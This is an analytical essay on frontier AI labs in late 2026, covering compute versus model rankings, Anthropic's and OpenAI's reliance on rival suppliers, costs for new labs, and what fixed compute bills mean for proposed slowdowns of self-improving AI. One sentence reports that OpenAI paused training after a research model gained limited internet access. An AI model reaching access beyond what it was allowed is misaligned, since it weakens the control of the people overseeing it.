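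In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. Humans were still involved even where AI had taken over parts of the work. But in late November, DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited recursive self-improvement for Gemini's recovery, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026).

The two statements are compatible if Kavukcuoglu meant only that AI helps to build the next model, because the October finding was about whether the whole process had sped up. That finding probably deserves more weight, since it comes from a formal risk assessment and not an interview, although newer models could also have changed the result within a month or two.

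According to The Next Web, Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called self-improving AI "a key component of the AI investment thesis" and acknowledged that present revenues don't justify the spending. If he is right, some data center spending is a bet on faster research as much as on future customers.

### Compute and model rankings in late 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most compute for frontier AI at the end of 2025, and they also had the strongest models in the fall of 2026. Artificial Analysis put Google back among the top three labs on 30 September, when Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 and tied GPT-6 Astra.

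| Lab | Rank by chips for its own frontier models | Rank by chips in the whole company | Models, fall 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 3 | Top three |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 1 | Top three |
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | Top three |
| Meta | 4 | 2 | Outside the top three |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | Outside the top three |

The labs' results match the compute they use for frontier models better than their companies' total compute, which would have put Meta second. This is weak evidence, because with five labs, the same three would lead in both compute and results by chance one time in ten. Good results also partly explain the greater compute, since a lab with good models earns more and can rent more machines. Anthropic's growth in 2026 is the obvious example.

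Compute doesn't predict the order of the top three. OpenAI probably had the most compute for its own models, but in November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked OpenAI's best model second.

An AI lab's standing can change quickly, as Google's did this year. In August its flagship model was late and several of its best-known researchers had left. The research firm SemiAnalysis blamed a "fundamental lack of conviction", arguing that Google had sold its rivals computing capacity that DeepMind needed. According to DeepTech深科技, SemiAnalysis no longer counted DeepMind as a frontier lab. Within about two months Google had a model that matched GPT-6 Astra and scored 23 points above Google's last full-size release.

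No company can build a data center that fast, so a sudden increase in Google's total capacity can't explain the recovery. Google may have moved existing chips to DeepMind, or the model may have been late. Argon also used more than twice as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra (62,000 against 27,000), so part of its score may come from longer reasoning. At the end of September, only selected users could try Argon.

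Meta and xAI are harder to rank against each other. xAI had the least compute of the five for its own models at the end of 2025 and has added little since, so its position is what we would expect if more compute produces better models. Meta's late release of Muse shows that a company can own large numbers of chips long before it has a comparably strong model.

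## What follows when labs rent from their rivals and owe fixed bills?

Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their compute from companies that compete with them. Those suppliers could use this dependence to pressure the labs, but most would lose more than they gained by doing so while the present contracts last. The most immediate risk to Anthropic is that SpaceX can end their lease in 2027. Fixed compute bills make a long slowdown in AI development expensive, but they are a much smaller obstacle to one lasting a few weeks.

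### Who supplies, funds and competes with whom

| Supplier | What Anthropic gets | What OpenAI gets | Money for Anthropic | Competing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU capacity | Cloud capacity | About $10 billion in 2026, up to $20 billion more | Gemini |
| Amazon | Trainium capacity | Trainium capacity | About $5 billion in 2026, up to $15 billion more | Its own models |
| Microsoft | Azure capacity | Azure capacity | Up to $5 billion | Its own models |
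| SpaceX | Nvidia capacity | None reported | None reported | xAI's Grok |
| Nvidia | Chips, through cloud providers | Chips, and a guarantee in Ohio | Up to $10 billion | Not its main business |
| AMD | Up to 2 GW of chips | 6 GW of chips | Up to $5 billion | Not its main business |
| Broadcom | Leased TPU systems | OpenAI's own chip | Up to $42 billion of postponed rent | Not its main business |

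Zinner found in the prospectus that Google, Amazon and Microsoft also buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products. The three companies sell those models to others as well. Google's position is the most complicated because it supplies Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta while buying capacity from SpaceX, whose Grok competes with Gemini.

OpenAI has similar ties. In one set of its accounts, about 81 percent of the cost of revenue went to Microsoft, which also owns part of OpenAI, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI can also gain a stake in its supplier AMD, which in October 2025 granted it warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares. OpenAI earns these partly by taking delivery of chips.

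OpenAI has since spread its orders more widely, but both it and Anthropic depend on rivals for more than half of their signed cloud and chip contracts. Microsoft and Amazon account for $388 billion, or 53 percent, of the $730.4 billion that the tracker AIStockWire counts for OpenAI. Oracle, OpenAI's largest supplier, doesn't build frontier models. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX come to $396.7 billion, which is 59 percent of AIStockWire's total for Anthropic if the tracker uses the same amounts for those contracts.

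### What a supplier could do to a customer

Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus that the incentives of the three big cloud companies "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that its compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" by suppliers, as KSL reports. The public version adds that suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to Forlini. Companies have to list such risks in a prospectus, so the warnings don't show that any supplier plans to act this way.

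Google has the clearest reason to put its own computing needs ahead of its customers', since its sales to rivals may already have left DeepMind short of capacity. It could do so without breaking a contract, either by keeping its newest TPUs for Gemini and offering customers the older ones, or by turning down requests for capacity beyond what it has already promised.

A price increase would mostly affect new orders, assuming existing contracts fix prices or pricing formulas. The three big cloud providers can renegotiate when Anthropic's minimum commitments end in the mid-2030s. But Anthropic keeps needing more capacity than it has ordered, and a supplier can charge a high price for the extra now.

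SpaceX could do more damage, and sooner. Early in 2027 it gains the right to end each of its two agreements with Anthropic on 90 days' notice, which would leave Anthropic only three months to replace the lost capacity. Judging by the fees, the agreements cover nearly 0.7 gigawatts, or 14 to 23 percent of the 3 to 5 gigawatts Anthropic probably has running in late 2026.

Forlini quotes Anthropic's warning that its suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs, which "could inform their competitive strategies". For example, a cloud provider knows how many chips a lab has ordered, of what kind and for which month, so it could guess when the lab will start a larger training run, even without seeing any of the lab's data.

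A rival can also gain rights to a building by guaranteeing the rent. *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown* (Brinsa, 2026) argues that Google's backing for Anthropic's data center leases in Kentucky can secure rights to the capacity as well as reassure lenders. Google has a similar right at Lake Mariner, where it can take over Fluidstack's lease after a default. If Anthropic's sales collapsed, Google might end up with sites meant for Claude. Google would also have to pay for them, so this is a poor way to attack a healthy rival.

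### What holds the suppliers back

The long contracts protect Anthropic as well as binding it. For instance, neither side can cancel the Broadcom-related leases unless there is a default. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, and no other buyer in its tracker has a contract with that label. But the published terms for the three cloud contracts mostly describe how Anthropic can leave. Outsiders know far less about how much a supplier would owe for late delivery, which matters just as much.

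Amazon also has a large financial stake in Anthropic's success. Its investment agreements cap its ownership at 12 percent, and it probably owns close to that, since $6.2 billion of its loans to Anthropic haven't converted to shares because doing so would have put it over the cap. Parekh valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion in October, which would make a 12 percent stake worth roughly $240 billion, more than twice the $110 billion minimum Amazon will receive under its contract. In one quarter, Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain, mainly on its Anthropic shares, which is more than Anthropic's minimum payments in an average year.

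Google's cap is 14.99 percent, though either investor can waive its cap. Google's incentives are more mixed because Gemini competes directly with Claude. A customer that moved from Claude to Gemini would lower the value of Google's shares in Anthropic but raise Google's own revenue.

Google and Amazon can profit from their stakes in Anthropic, but they have little control over the company and can't outvote its founders. Anthropic says that "strategic business partners" are the main holders of its non-voting shares, while its co-founders' company has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters.

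SpaceX has no reported stake, but if it ended the lease, it would have to replace about $37 billion a year in revenue, either by finding new tenants or by earning far more from Grok. Its largest customer, apparently Anthropic, brought in 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic's full fee of $9.3 billion a quarter would raise that share to about half if SpaceX's other revenue stayed the same. Parekh credits the AI business with SpaceX's first profit as a public company.

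While chips are scarce, SpaceX could probably find other tenants, so the prospect of losing Anthropic's payments would be less of a deterrent to cancelling. Elon Musk would also have a reason to take the machines back if xAI had a promising model and too little compute to train it. Still, SpaceX seems more likely to demand a higher fee by threatening to cancel than to end the deal suddenly.

Anthropic can also move work between suppliers, using its own software to assign jobs to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. It says this software took "years of significant investment to build". Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* quotes an analyst, Rolfes, who thinks the variety of suppliers gives Anthropic more room for error than a smaller lab has.

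The software helps only if another supplier has machines free, and it doesn't remove Anthropic's dependence on Google's chip designs. Google's cloud minimum and the Broadcom-related leases, both for TPUs, come to $282.5 billion, almost a third of Anthropic's $895.4 billion total in early November. Anthropic Direct makes Anthropic less dependent on renting from Google, but Google would still have designed many of the machines.

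In 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic and decided that neither qualified for a merger investigation. In a January 2025 study of the same two partnerships and Microsoft's with OpenAI, US Federal Trade Commission staff warned that such deals could make it harder for labs to switch suppliers, limit other developers' access to compute, and give cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. Both reviews came before the large contracts of 2026, which make the concerns about switching and access more serious.

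### What early buying does to newcomers

Large advance orders probably make it harder for a new lab to reach the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic hold 89 percent of the contract value in AIStockWire's tracker. Microsoft has another $70.9 billion and Meta $65.2 billion, which leaves about $32 billion, or 2 percent, for everyone else. The actual share held by everyone else is higher, since small labs' contracts are especially likely to go unreported.

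A new lab could still find some chips. At the end of 2025, about 6.2 million H100-equivalents, or 39 percent of the world total, were outside Google's and Meta's fleets and not in use by OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. That was ten times what xAI used. But other businesses were already using many of those chips, and a frontier lab needs hundreds of thousands of chips that it can use together.

Price is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a new lab wanted 620,000 H100-equivalents, as many as xAI had:

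1. At the upper estimate of what Anthropic first paid SpaceX, $4,200 a month for each, the lab would pay $2.6 billion a month.
2. If it could get them at the cost of owning and running them, it would pay far less. They need about 0.7 gigawatts, which costs about $6 billion a year at Epoch AI's estimate, or $0.5 billion a month.

A real long-term contract would cost more than the second figure because the supplier needs a profit. Still, the gap shows the value of being able to order early. Large labs pay the premium for short-term capacity on only part of their compute, while a lab that suppliers won't trust with a ten-year contract may have to pay it on nearly all of its compute.

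New companies also need a backer with good credit. Even Anthropic relies on Broadcom's credit for its TPU leases. Forkast reports that Volta, a seven-month-old supplier, needed J.P. Morgan to issue a $1.3 billion letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the party that owes the money doesn't.

Small labs could also lose some of the companies they rent from. Musk wrote on 25 October that lenders had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. He predicted that many of the more than 200 neoclouds would fail or merge. Musk owns a competing supplier, so he isn't neutral, and lenders still back deals with strong guarantees, such as the $63 billion chip deal reported in November. If he is even partly right, small labs will have fewer suppliers, and the large cloud companies will gain power over prices.

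Overbuilding would have the opposite effect. If Anthropic and OpenAI had ordered too much computing capacity for 2029, they or their suppliers would have spare machines to rent out cheaply. The falling cost of AI also helps newcomers, but mainly to sell what leading models could already do a year earlier.

### Do fixed bills make it harder to slow down?

A lab that slows its research still has to pay for its computers. Nearly all of Anthropic's bill for the year to September 2027 is firm, while most of its customers can leave at short notice. Anthropic says in its prospectus that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet the commitments, Kahn reports. If growth depends on better models, a lab with large bills has a strong reason to keep improving its models quickly.

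Karpf (2026) argues more broadly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that companies racing for market share and investors' money shouldn't set their own pace, and points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when it called for a slowdown. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. Neither argument depends on compute contracts, but it is reasonable to infer that the contracts add to the pressure both describe.

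Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) called for slower progress without a halt to training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Under that limit, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

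Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days on its own. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) says this wait could grow over time. Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work.

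OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

The compute bills for these periods can be worked out from yearly totals. The amounts for Anthropic use the $70.7 billion reported by EconoTimes, and the one for OpenAI uses its estimated third-quarter rate of $55 billion a year:

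| Measure | Length | Whole compute bill for that time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's voluntary wait | 14 days | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic's delay in pretraining | At least 6 weeks | At least $8.1 billion |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60–90 days | $11.6–17.4 billion |
| OpenAI's pause | 11 days | $1.7 billion |

Each of these measures wastes far less than the whole bill. OpenAI's customers could still use ChatGPT during the pause. Anthropic's wait keeps the new model out of research into more capable AI for two weeks, but older models can still help with it, and the rule doesn't stop Anthropic from selling the new one. The delay in pretraining frees chips for other work. If Anthropic divides its research compute as OpenAI did in 2024, final training runs use only about a tenth of it.

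Investors didn't seem worried either. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh, though that may only mean that investors considered 14 days harmless. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, also considers 14 days harmless, and finds the promise badly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach dangerous abilities. A 14-day wait per generation would then add only 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

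### Can the spare capacity serve customers?

If a lab cuts back its research, it can use the chips to serve customers, and their payments then help to cover the bills. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, base a slowdown on this idea. Labs would publish how they use their compute, auditors would check the figures, and capacity would move away from research that makes models more capable. Their example uses invented but plausible shares:

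| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research to make models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Anthropic's real figures are similar. It spent $2.4 billion on running models for customers in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, and about $9.0 billion on compute and infrastructure in total, based on the percentage Zinner gives, so the customers' share was about 27 percent. Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research compute is larger than Zinner's total, so it probably includes other costs. If it is right, the customers' share was only 20 percent. Either way, Anthropic has a lot of research capacity that it could move.

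Selling the added capacity would be harder, because going from 19 to 51 percent means serving 2.7 times as much. If prices stayed the same and Anthropic's sales kept growing at the third quarter's rate of 47 percent a quarter, they would take about eight months to rise that much. In a shortage like that of 2026, some of the new capacity would sell immediately. But if every lab moved its research chips to customers at the same time, prices would probably fall.

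So the reply works well for a slowdown of weeks or months, but it is weaker for one lasting several years, because Anthropic's payments rise to an average of $117 billion a year from October 2027. At that rate, Anthropic would owe $19–29 billion for a 60-to-90-day wait. Customers might also stop increasing their spending each year if the models stopped improving.

Anthropic could still afford a fairly long slowdown, because its cash and credit would last for several years even if its revenue stopped growing. A slowdown would be much harder for OpenAI, which has larger losses and hasn't publicly disclosed comparable reserves. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year probably isn't enough time to make AI safe, so a longer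 slowdown would be more likely to make a real difference, but it would also be harder for OpenAI to afford.

A lab that slows down alone also risks losing customers to a rival with a better model. A shared limit would reduce that loss, but Amodei says some kinds of coordination between labs are "legally challenging" without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. How much each lab lost would also depend on the details of the limit, and Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what "pacing" means. Making labs wait before using new models in research would cost them little, whereas a cap on research compute would favor labs with enough customers to use the freed machines.
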